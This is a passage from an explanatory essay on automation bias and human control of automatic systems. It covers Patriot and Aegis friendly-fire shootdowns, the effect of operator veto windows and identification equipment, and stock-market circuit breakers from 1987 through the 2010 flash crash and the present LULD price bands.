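The forces also had no shared picture of the airspace. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar planes could all track aircraft, but they lacked the communication links and software to combine their tracks reliably. A battery's closest connection was with its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The battery that shot down the Tornado was especially isolated because its communications equipment hadn't arrived, but properly equipped batteries also had trouble sharing information. The F/A-18 case shows that connecting batteries to one another isn't enough if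 they share the same wrong information.

Finally, the Board criticised how Patriot operated, including its software and displays. The operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced a few missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

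### How crews came to trust the system

The Army had good reason to know that automatic mode was risky. According to Hawley, engineers adapted it from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had few friendly objects to avoid, and its users would accept almost any risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse. Early studies, including some of Hawley's own, found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army advised against using it when Patriot entered service in 1984.

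In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people couldn't manage each engagement fast enough. The Army was very confident in the system after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about overreliance on automation in air defence, but it had no effect. Afterwards, he writes, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

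Later tests revealed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. In his 2007 report, Hawley writes that developers looked for technical fixes but did not fully solve the problem, and that training and procedures did not account for it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Officials often dismissed operators' difficulties in tests as isolated training problems, yet training never addressed most of them.

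An Army board criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Crews could pass by performing routines correctly, so they seldom had to question a classification. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. This led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The board concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training.

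Long periods of inactivity made it harder for operators to check the computer. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator might see nothing unusual for days and then have to decide within a minute whether the computer was wrong.

Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he had a stake in showing that he was right. His team set out to explain how the Army had reached this position and didn't reconstruct each operator's actions, so its account can't show that a better-trained crew would have spared the Tornado. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the way the Army had taught crews to trust the system, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on Hawley alone.

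### How often Patriot was wrong

The error rate was high per engagement but very low per flight. American batteries fired at 11 targets, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, so the chance that Patriot would shoot down the aircraft on any one sortie was about 1 in 20,500.

| What one counts | Friendly aircraft shot down | Total | Rate |
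| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Patriot engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 2 | about 41,000 | about 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries | 2 | millions | about 1 in a million or less |

The engagement rate is the share of Patriot's engagements in which the target was friendly, while the sortie rate is the share of friendly flights that Patriot fired on. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1, according to the Defense Science Board.

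A formula connects the two rates:

share of wrong engagements = *fN* / (*fN* + *M*)

Here *f* is the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft on one sortie, *N* is the number of sorties and *M* is the number of enemy missiles engaged. With *f* at 1 in 20,500, *N* at 41,000 and *M* at 9, the result is 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%. If Patriot had engaged 200 missiles and *f* had stayed the same, the share would have been only 1%. With a single missile it would have been 67%. The same system with the same settings can therefore look accurate in a heavy missile attack and dangerous in a light one. (A heavy attack might also produce more false tracks, which would raise *f*.)

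With only nine missiles to engage, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties to keep friendly aircraft to 1% of its targets. Its actual error rate was 22 times higher.

The ratio also affects how much weight a crew should give to a missing IFF reply. Suppose a new track is 4,000 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, and 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer a challenge. A missile never answers, so silence leaves odds of 40 to 1 in favour of a friendly aircraft. If 10% fail to answer, the odds are 400 to 1.

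The rest of the evidence then has to come from the flight path. At the lower failure rate, if all real missiles fit the computer's criteria and one friendly aircraft in ten also does, the odds are still 4 to 1 that a matching track is friendly. If only one friendly aircraft in a hundred fits, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the track is a missile. These percentages are assumptions, and the calculation treats a failed transponder and a missile-like path as unrelated. But it shows why the British inquiry's complaint about broad criteria mattered so much. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a match is weak evidence unless the criteria exclude almost all friendly aircraft.

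The decision to fire on the Tornado looks worse when the 11 engagements are separated by how the target was classified. American crews engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only target of the 11 that the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and it was a friendly aircraft.

The figures are rough. With only 11 engagements, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong ones runs from about 2% to 52%. Many of the 41,000 sorties may never have come within range of a Patriot battery, so the risk near one was probably higher than 1 in 20,500. Counting only shootdowns leaves out both misclassifications that didn't lead to a launch and cases where crews correctly held fire. For example, crews left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were predicted to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot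 Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

The sortie rate is more useful to a pilot, who had a risk of about 1 in 700 of being shot down by Patriot over 30 average sorties. The engagement rate matters more to a crew deciding whether to fire, and almost one in five of the targets that American crews engaged was on their own side. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war.

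## Did giving operators more control prevent friendly fire?

Giving operators more control has not reliably prevented friendly fire. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Army made it harder for a battery to fire without a person's consent, but did much less to help crews judge what was on their screens. The US Navy had preferred human decisions from the start, yet one cruiser captain ordered missiles fired at an airliner in 1988, and another ordered them fired at American jets in 2024. In March 2026, according to press reports, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down three American F-15Es.

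### What the Army changed

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory reported on the shootdowns in October 2004, after months of reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives the report's two main recommendations. The Army should rework Patriot's automation so that operators made the final decision to fire, and it should reconsider how much expertise a crew needs. The team then spent five years helping the Army carry out parts of these recommendations.

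The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, had already gone further. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. No Patriot fired again during the war, but there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at either, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

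The Army's main technical change was Weapon Safe, a feature introduced to replace the launcher-standby practice that had failed in the F/A-18 case. Weapon Safe blocks automatic engagements and requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This removes the specific problem that crews faced in 2003, but it doesn't help operators decide whether to consent.

The Army also added more oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a shot. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach crews to query the computer about how it classified a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is sometimes wrong.

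Other reforms faded. The Army didn't lengthen training much, and most of the changes were additions to the old courses. Hawley's team tried a different method, in which expert operators taught soldiers from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice (repeated exercises aimed at specific weaknesses). The trial went well by the team's own criteria, though the Armed Forces Journal article gives no scores. Afterwards units could get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

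The Army's personnel system also seldom kept operators in one job long enough to become even competent, which Hawley estimates takes several years of full-time work. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, reported after a trial of Patriot that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the test script. He gives no count, so it is unclear whether such incidents had become less common.

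### Why an operator may not be in control

For about 20 years, American rules had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. According to Hawley, nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and officials would claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

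A crew that approves whatever the computer proposes prevents no mistaken shots, but its approval still takes time. The crew could therefore do worse than the automatic mode, shooting at the same friendly aircraft and missing more real missiles.

Hawley's claim goes slightly too far. Even an unskilled crew can obey an order to hold fire, and a separate consent step can stop an unintended launch, like the one that may have brought down the Navy F/A-18 in 2003. But neither benefit depends on the crew's judgement, which the Army was relying on to catch the computer's mistakes.

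Hawley and colleagues explain this judgement using researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which requires a person to perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what it will do next. An operator who reads "missile" beside a symbol has completed only the first step. Understanding might mean knowing that an aircraft starting its descent can fit the computer's criteria for a missile, and projection might mean knowing how the track should change over the next half-minute if it really is a missile. Supervising an automatic system makes all three steps harder, because operators with little to do lose track of the situation and their skills gradually decline.

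Hawley spent years urging the Army to train crews better, but he has come to doubt that training alone can solve the problem. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. His support for better training is compatible with these doubts if training makes a crew more likely to catch an error, but never likely enough for designers to count on it.

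He doesn't oppose automatic fire. In a heavy missile attack, operators who trust the machine too little and insist on controlling every shot could be overwhelmed. He sets three conditions for using such systems prudently:

- Users must accept that the system makes mistakes and learn from experience when to trust it.
- Crews must train on hard cases until they understand how the system works.
- Developers must test the system with its operators early enough to change the design. The usual practice leaves most of this testing until the design is nearly complete.

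More time alone doesn't stop people from trusting a system uncritically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how the UK Post Office prosecuted 736 of its branch managers for embezzlement because of a faulty accounting system. Nobody there had to decide in seconds, but the organisation still found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were stealing than that the software was wrong.

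The Georgetown study also cites an experiment in which drivers who had first used a more capable driver-assistance system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Kahn and colleagues don't report the size of the effect. Similarly, Patriot's reputation for shooting at missiles in 1991 may have led its crews to trust it to tell missiles from aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also note that time pressure, workload and stress can make automation bias stronger or weaker, but they leave these factors outside their study. Their cases therefore show that the bias occurs with and without a deadline, but not how much a deadline adds to it.

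### Similar weapons in two services

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can do much the same things, which allows a rough comparison between the two services. Kahn and colleagues compare the systems' functions and then look at how each service uses them.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Separate rules for sending IFF challenges, labelling tracks and removing false ones |
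| Machine proposes, person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" rules |
| Machine fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" rules |
| Official preference | Automatic mode was the default in 2002 guidance | Sailors make the decision |
| Training | Criticised for rote drills and trust in the system | Warns that parts of the system fail |

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the automatic rules are on. According to a 1991 Navy training manual, a crew's own IFF equipment may be faulty, and the crew should send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply.

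However, the manual makes an exception for emergencies. If time is short and there is no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the same assumption. The Navy's scepticism therefore protects friendly aircraft only while there is time to act on it.

The comparison can't show which service has the safer approach, because ships and land batteries work in different airspace against different threats, and neither service publishes how often its crews rightly held fire. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry risks, citing the 2003 shootdowns for Patriot and the USS Vincennes for Aegis. A month after their study came out, another Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet.

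### Shootings that people decided

The Vincennes crew mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against automation. That label doesn't fit very well because, by the paper's own account, the crew didn't weigh the system's information and reject it. They seem not to have taken it in, which in Endsley's terms is a failure to understand information that was there to perceive. A machine with a rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have held fire, but officers writing its rules under the same warnings might not have included that exception.

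The crew of the USS Gettysburg had much worse information. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. People on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times, which quotes the Navy's investigation. Two Super Hornets still in the air appeared on the ship's system as "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

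The captain decided to fire. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. A second missile, launched about a minute later, passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults that investigators found:

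- The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know that it wasn't working.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had become unreliable in the preceding weeks and hours.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.
- A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

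Even so, the investigators concluded that the captain had enough evidence to make the right choice. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's preference for human decisions evidently did not protect this crew from automation bias.

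The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), puts more weight on teamwork. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates firmly challenging a decision they think is wrong. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The Navy has blacked out many of the conclusions in the public version, so it is hard to judge how much the captain was to blame.

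Stopping the attack took longer than starting it. At about the time of the first shot, somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile was in the air well before that order. Supervised weapons depend on a person being able to call off an attack, and here that took far longer than the 17 to 90 seconds people take to respond to alarms in laboratory studies.

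Much less is known about the incident in Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the region, says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during an Iranian attack by aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. The statement doesn't say whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft.

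In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 probably shot down the US jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says a single pilot fired three missiles. Its source added that an Iranian drone had recently killed six American troops at a Kuwaiti port and that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar detected the jets.

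Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data still listed the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire in September. But investigators don't appear to have published final findings about the cause. If the press accounts are right, the decision to fire was a human one, made by a pilot in a cockpit. It isn't known whether he could see the aircraft, what his controllers told him or whether the IFF equipment on either side was working.

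The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were expecting an attack, as were the Kuwaitis, according to press accounts, and this seems to have contributed to all three incidents. Requiring a person's approval gives little protection against such errors, because the person may see more danger than the machine's data indicate.

### When a short veto window is a real check

A veto helps only if the operator stops wrong shots more often than right ones. Suppose a system proposes 11 engagements, the number American Patriot batteries carried out in 2003, and that nine of the targets are missiles and two are friendly aircraft. Suppose also that an operator with independent information would stop 80% of the shots at friendly aircraft and 5% of the shots at missiles. These percentages are invented. The table shows the average results if every interceptor hits its target.

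| Arrangement | Friendly aircraft hit | Missiles let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No human check | 2.0 | 0 |
| Veto window, informed operator, always in time | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Veto window, informed operator, in time for half the decisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Prior consent, informed operator, in time for half the decisions | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| Veto window, operator stops one shot in five at random | 1.6 | 1.8 |

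The last row represents an operator who has been told to be sceptical but has no information for judging when the machine is wrong. On average, this operator saves 0.4 friendly aircraft and lets 1.8 missiles through. Telling crews to question the machine without giving them a way to check it mostly replaces friendly fire with missed missiles.

The middle rows show what happens when the window is too short to finish the check. Under a veto window, the system fires anyway, so friendly aircraft lose most of their protection. Under prior consent, which is how Weapon Safe works, the system doesn't fire, and more than half the missiles get through. Prior consent therefore suits a quiet sky full of friendly aircraft but works badly against a salvo. Commanders need to be able to switch between the two settings, and crews need to know which one is in force.

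Independent information has to come from a source that could give a different result from the machine's, such as a flight schedule or a different kind of sensor. A second battery with the same radar and software provides a much weaker check, as the F/A-18 pilot's death in 2003 showed. On the Gettysburg, several sources that should have been independent had failed or degraded together.

Practice affects how fast operators respond and how often they are right. It has to include cases where the right answer is to stop, because crews who train only on real threats learn to approve. People who will work together also have to train together. The captain of the Gettysburg lost situational awareness, and investigators found that his team couldn't help him regain it.

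How long an operator needs to veto a shot depends on what they already know. An operator who knows that a friendly jet is due from the north can veto a shot in that direction within a few seconds. Finding out whether any jets are still in the air takes longer, so the fixed five-second minimum that one advocacy group proposes would do little for an operator who has to check. Before relying on a veto, designers can test trained crews in a simulator by inserting friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified and counting how many of the shots at them the crews veto in time. They also need to count how many shots at real missiles the crews veto by mistake.

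### The case for better identification

Instead of changing who makes the decision, armed forces could make sure that fewer friendly aircraft look like threats. The expected number of friendly aircraft hit is roughly:

number of flights × share with no IFF reply × share that match a threat × share the operator approves

Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft fly near a battery. If 10% don't answer the IFF challenge, 1% of those that don't answer fly like a missile, and the operator approves half of the resulting shots, the battery hits five friendly aircraft. Cutting the IFF failure rate to 1% reduces that to 0.5. To get the same result through human judgement, the operator would have to stop 95% of the wrong shots instead of 50%. No study of Patriot crews suggests they could do this within seconds.

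Unlike stricter approval, making aircraft answer IFF queries more reliably doesn't let any more missiles through, because a missile never sends a friendly reply.

The formula treats its factors as unrelated, but in practice they often aren't. When the ship's own IFF equipment fails, every friendly aircraft appears silent, so the crew can't use a missing reply to distinguish friend from enemy. Operators who don't know about the failure will still treat the silence as evidence of a threat, which makes them more likely to approve the shot. Fixing the equipment therefore both reduces the number of wrong proposals and gives operators better evidence about those that remain.

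After the Gettysburg shooting, officials told TWZ that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. It hasn't published results that show whether the corrections or the training has done more to prevent friendly fire.

Identification equipment can also block a crew's shot automatically, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person checking the machine. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary, says that the Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends a coded challenge before any shot and won't fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. If that is true, the jets' replies either never came or never reached the part of the system that could have blocked the launch. An interlock like this needs no time for deliberation and isn't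 affected by what the crew expects to see, but it fails when the IFF equipment does.

Better IFF wouldn't have prevented every shootdown. Aegis had already identified the airliner correctly when the Vincennes fired, so the failure was in conveying that to the crew. Better IFF might not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003 either, if Hawley is right that the track came from radar interference.

A cheaper improvement would be to show operators whether their identification equipment is working. Crews could test it regularly by challenging a friendly aircraft whose position they already know. If that aircraft doesn't answer, the system should warn them not to treat silence as a sign of a threat. The sailors on watch on the Gettysburg had no such warning, and neither did the Ohio grid operators in 2003, whose alarm system couldn't alert them to its own failure.

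## Why do exchanges halt trading by machine, and does it help?

Unlike a warship's crew, an exchange can enter a safe state by stopping trading while people look for the cause of a fall. Prices can collapse within seconds, so exchanges let a computer start the halt when prices change by an amount set in advance. Traders then decide what to buy or sell when the market reopens. Automatic halts and price limits prevent some trades at absurd prices. It is much less certain that they calm a falling market, and traders may sell faster when they expect a halt.

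### The first market circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Stocks traded in New York and futures on them in Chicago, under different rules. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.) A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady recommended that the exchanges agree on when they would all halt trading. A year after the crash they introduced a circuit breaker for the whole stock market, but the SEC, the American stock regulator, at first approved it only as a pilot.

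Under the first thresholds, a fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for an hour and a fall of 400 stopped it for two. The futures exchange in Chicago had its own, much tighter limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Halted by 'Circuit Breaker'* (1990) describes a morning in August 1990 when S&P 500 futures fell 5 points within ten minutes of the opening and trading stopped for two minutes. Prices kept falling afterwards, almost to the next limit at 12 points, and then rallied. Supporters and critics of halts could both cite this episode, and most later ones are just as ambiguous.

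When a threshold is set in points, a smaller percentage fall triggers it as the index rises. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the two thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the Dow had risen so far that these were falls of only 4.5% and 7.1%. On 27 October the Dow reached the first threshold at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and in less than 25 minutes the index reached the second, which closed the market for the day. The Dow rose 4.7% the next day. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a broker's guide, lists the October 1997 halt as the only market-wide one before 2020.

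The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher. From 1998 until 2013, according to an SEC bulletin, the Dow had to fall 10%, 20% or 30% to trigger a halt. On 6 May 2010 it fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, so the market-wide rule was not triggered, though a much smaller automatic rule in Chicago was.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trades only on the Chicago exchange's computers. The standard account of what followed is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the futures and stock-market regulators. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its executive summary.

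The fund's staff had left the timing to a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The whole sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Under the nine percent rule, that volume could let the program sell about 2,400 more contracts, even though those firms had taken only about 200 off the market.

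*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini transaction over four days to show that high-frequency traders followed price changes in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of what the fund was selling. Somebody else had to buy the rest, but by 2:45 the value of waiting buy orders near the current price had fallen to less than 1% of its level that morning.

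| Time | E-mini futures |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stops trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| about 2:51 | The fund finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The price is close to its level before the drop |

The exchange's safeguard, called Stop Logic, is meant to prevent chain reactions of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level of the next order, and so on. Before carrying out stop orders, the computer checks whether they would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or about 0.6% at that day's low. If they would, it suspends trades for five seconds, during which traders can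 still enter, change or cancel orders. It then holds an auction, as it does every morning, to find one price at which to restart.

CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) reports that the futures hit their low for the day at 2:45:28 and says the exchange's safeguard arguably "worked very well". CME runs the exchange, and it published this four days after the crash, while people were looking for someone to blame. But the CFTC and SEC staffs also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause.

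The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, so its average rate rose from about 2,700 contracts a minute to about 6,700 after the pause. The price went up anyway, so the recovery must have come from other traders, who either bought more or stopped selling. That fits the exchange's explanation, though low prices might have attracted the same buyers a few seconds later without a pause.

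The five-second pause was too short for most people to think, since even the fastest full response in Stanton and Baber's review took 17 seconds. A trader already watching the E-mini might have cancelled an order, but the pause probably worked mainly by changing how computers traded. Orders were matched with each other in an auction instead of arriving one at a time in an almost empty market.

### Firms that paused on their own

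In the stock market, pauses that gave people time to think had worse results. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after an extreme price change so that staff could assess it. At about 2:45 many of these pauses began at once. Staff had to work out whether their price data was wrong, how much they had already lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades. Some feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. A few firms went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

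The exchanges stayed open while these firms were not trading. Ordinary investors' stop orders kept arriving, and in some stocks the only remaining offers to buy were stub quotes. Market makers post these quotes, at prices such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote, and never expect to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades that evening. Most stocks were back at sensible prices by about 3:00, once people had checked their data and resumed trading.

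Each firm's pause was reasonable, but it removed buyers without stopping sellers. A halt by the exchange stops both, but it has to cover every exchange where the stock trades. The New York Stock Exchange switched Accenture to a slower form of trading at 2:46:10, but orders went to other exchanges, and 104 seconds later somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent each. Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after New York slowed trading in its shares. CME Group also cites 3M, but by its own figures 3M reached its low almost five minutes before New York slowed trading in that stock.

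Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, called for more standardised "deep breath mechanisms" to halt trading briefly (*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*). Within weeks, regulators had approved one for single stocks. The rule stopped trading in a stock on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

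### The present American rules

The market-wide thresholds are now lower and refer to the S&P 500. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports the change, which took effect in 2013. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra gives the timetable:

| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
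| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop the market only once a day. They don't apply near the end of the trading day because a halt would run into the 4 p.m. close, when many funds have to trade. The S&P 500 fell more than 8% at its low on 6 May 2010, so the present rule would have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes.

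Stock-index futures stop trading when the stock market does. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if the E-mini falls 7% but the S&P 500 does not, futures trading continues and the exchange rejects any offer to sell below the limit. When the exchanges asked the SEC to make the market-wide halt rule permanent, they promised to test it, analyse every halt within six months and review the rule after any 5% fall. The SEC approved the change in 2022. Relay engineers also review trips to learn from them, but exchanges have far fewer cases to study.

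Single stocks have price bands, under a scheme called limit up-limit down. The 2010 rule stopped trading only after a stock had already traded at a bad price, whereas a band blocks the bad trade itself. The band is:

reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price over the last five minutes, and the computer updates it only when the new average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the exchanges that run the scheme, lists the percentage as 5% for large companies and 10% for most others priced above $3. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. Large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

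With a reference price of $25 and a 5% band, nobody can trade the stock below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer falls to $23.75, a 15-second limit state begins. If buyers take the shares on offer or the sellers withdraw them within that time, trading continues. Otherwise, trading stops for five minutes.

The band limits the speed of a fall more than its size. Suppose a stock falls steadily by *r*% a minute and trades evenly throughout. Its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago, so the current price is about 2.5*r*% below the average. The price reaches a 5% band when *r* is about 2, or slightly less because the reference price moves in steps. A large company's shares can therefore fall by half a percent a minute, losing 30% in an hour, without triggering a pause.

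Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, a ratio of 11.1%. Fifteen seconds gives a person very little time to act, so computers and traders already watching the stock must resolve most of the limit states that don't lead to a pause. If they fail, trading pauses for five minutes, which is long enough for someone to read a news report or telephone a client.

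Pauses rose 22.5% from 2024, to an average of 43 a day. The thousand or so large stocks in the top tier together had only about 0.4 pauses a day, while roughly two-thirds of all pauses were in smaller companies priced at $3 or more. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, and the exchanges made no substantive changes to the scheme in 2025. But the committee mostly counted how often pauses happened, and in which stocks. NERC sorts relay operations into useful and needless ones, but the committee didn't do this for pauses, so its figures can't be used to work out how often a pause was a false action.

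### How a stock starts trading again

After a pause, the exchange that lists the stock holds an auction. Its computer looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands. In this invented example, the figures are thousands of shares:

| Price | Buyers willing to pay this or more | Sellers willing to accept this or less | Shares that can trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $23.00 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
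| $23.50 | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| $24.00 | 550 | 600 | 550 |
| $24.50 | 300 | 800 | 300 |

The auction price is $24, and every order that trades gets that price. In continuous trading, a large sell order would have gone first to the highest bidder and then to lower and lower ones. The auction gives buyers time to arrive and lets them see roughly where the price will settle before they commit.

If a fall caused the pause, the auction's restart price normally can't be more than 5% below the band that stopped trading, which for the $25 stock means $22.56. If there are still too many sellers at that price, the pause lasts another five minutes and the limit moves down by another 5%, to $21.38. The exchanges added these extensions after a bad morning in August 2015, and also agreed that no exchange would resume trading before the one that lists the stock.

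### A different rule for the night

American exchanges plan to open overnight from 6 December 2026, and in August the SEC approved price bands that will apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time (SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026)). The lower band will be 20% below the official closing price or the last trade before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band will be 20% above whichever is higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last trade before 7:45 p.m. is at $46, it can trade overnight between $36.80 and $60. The bands have a minimum width, so a low-priced stock can move by a larger percentage.

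At night, the machine still blocks trades outside the bands, but hitting a band won't start a pause. People at the listing exchange decide whether to halt the stock, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the bands, and a halt lasts for the rest of the night. The SEC expects a halted stock to reopen in a later session with more buyers and sellers. Waiting is sensible because a five-minute pause at 2 a.m. does little good if potential buyers are asleep. But a thinly traded stock could fall by a fifth before anyone has to consider a halt.

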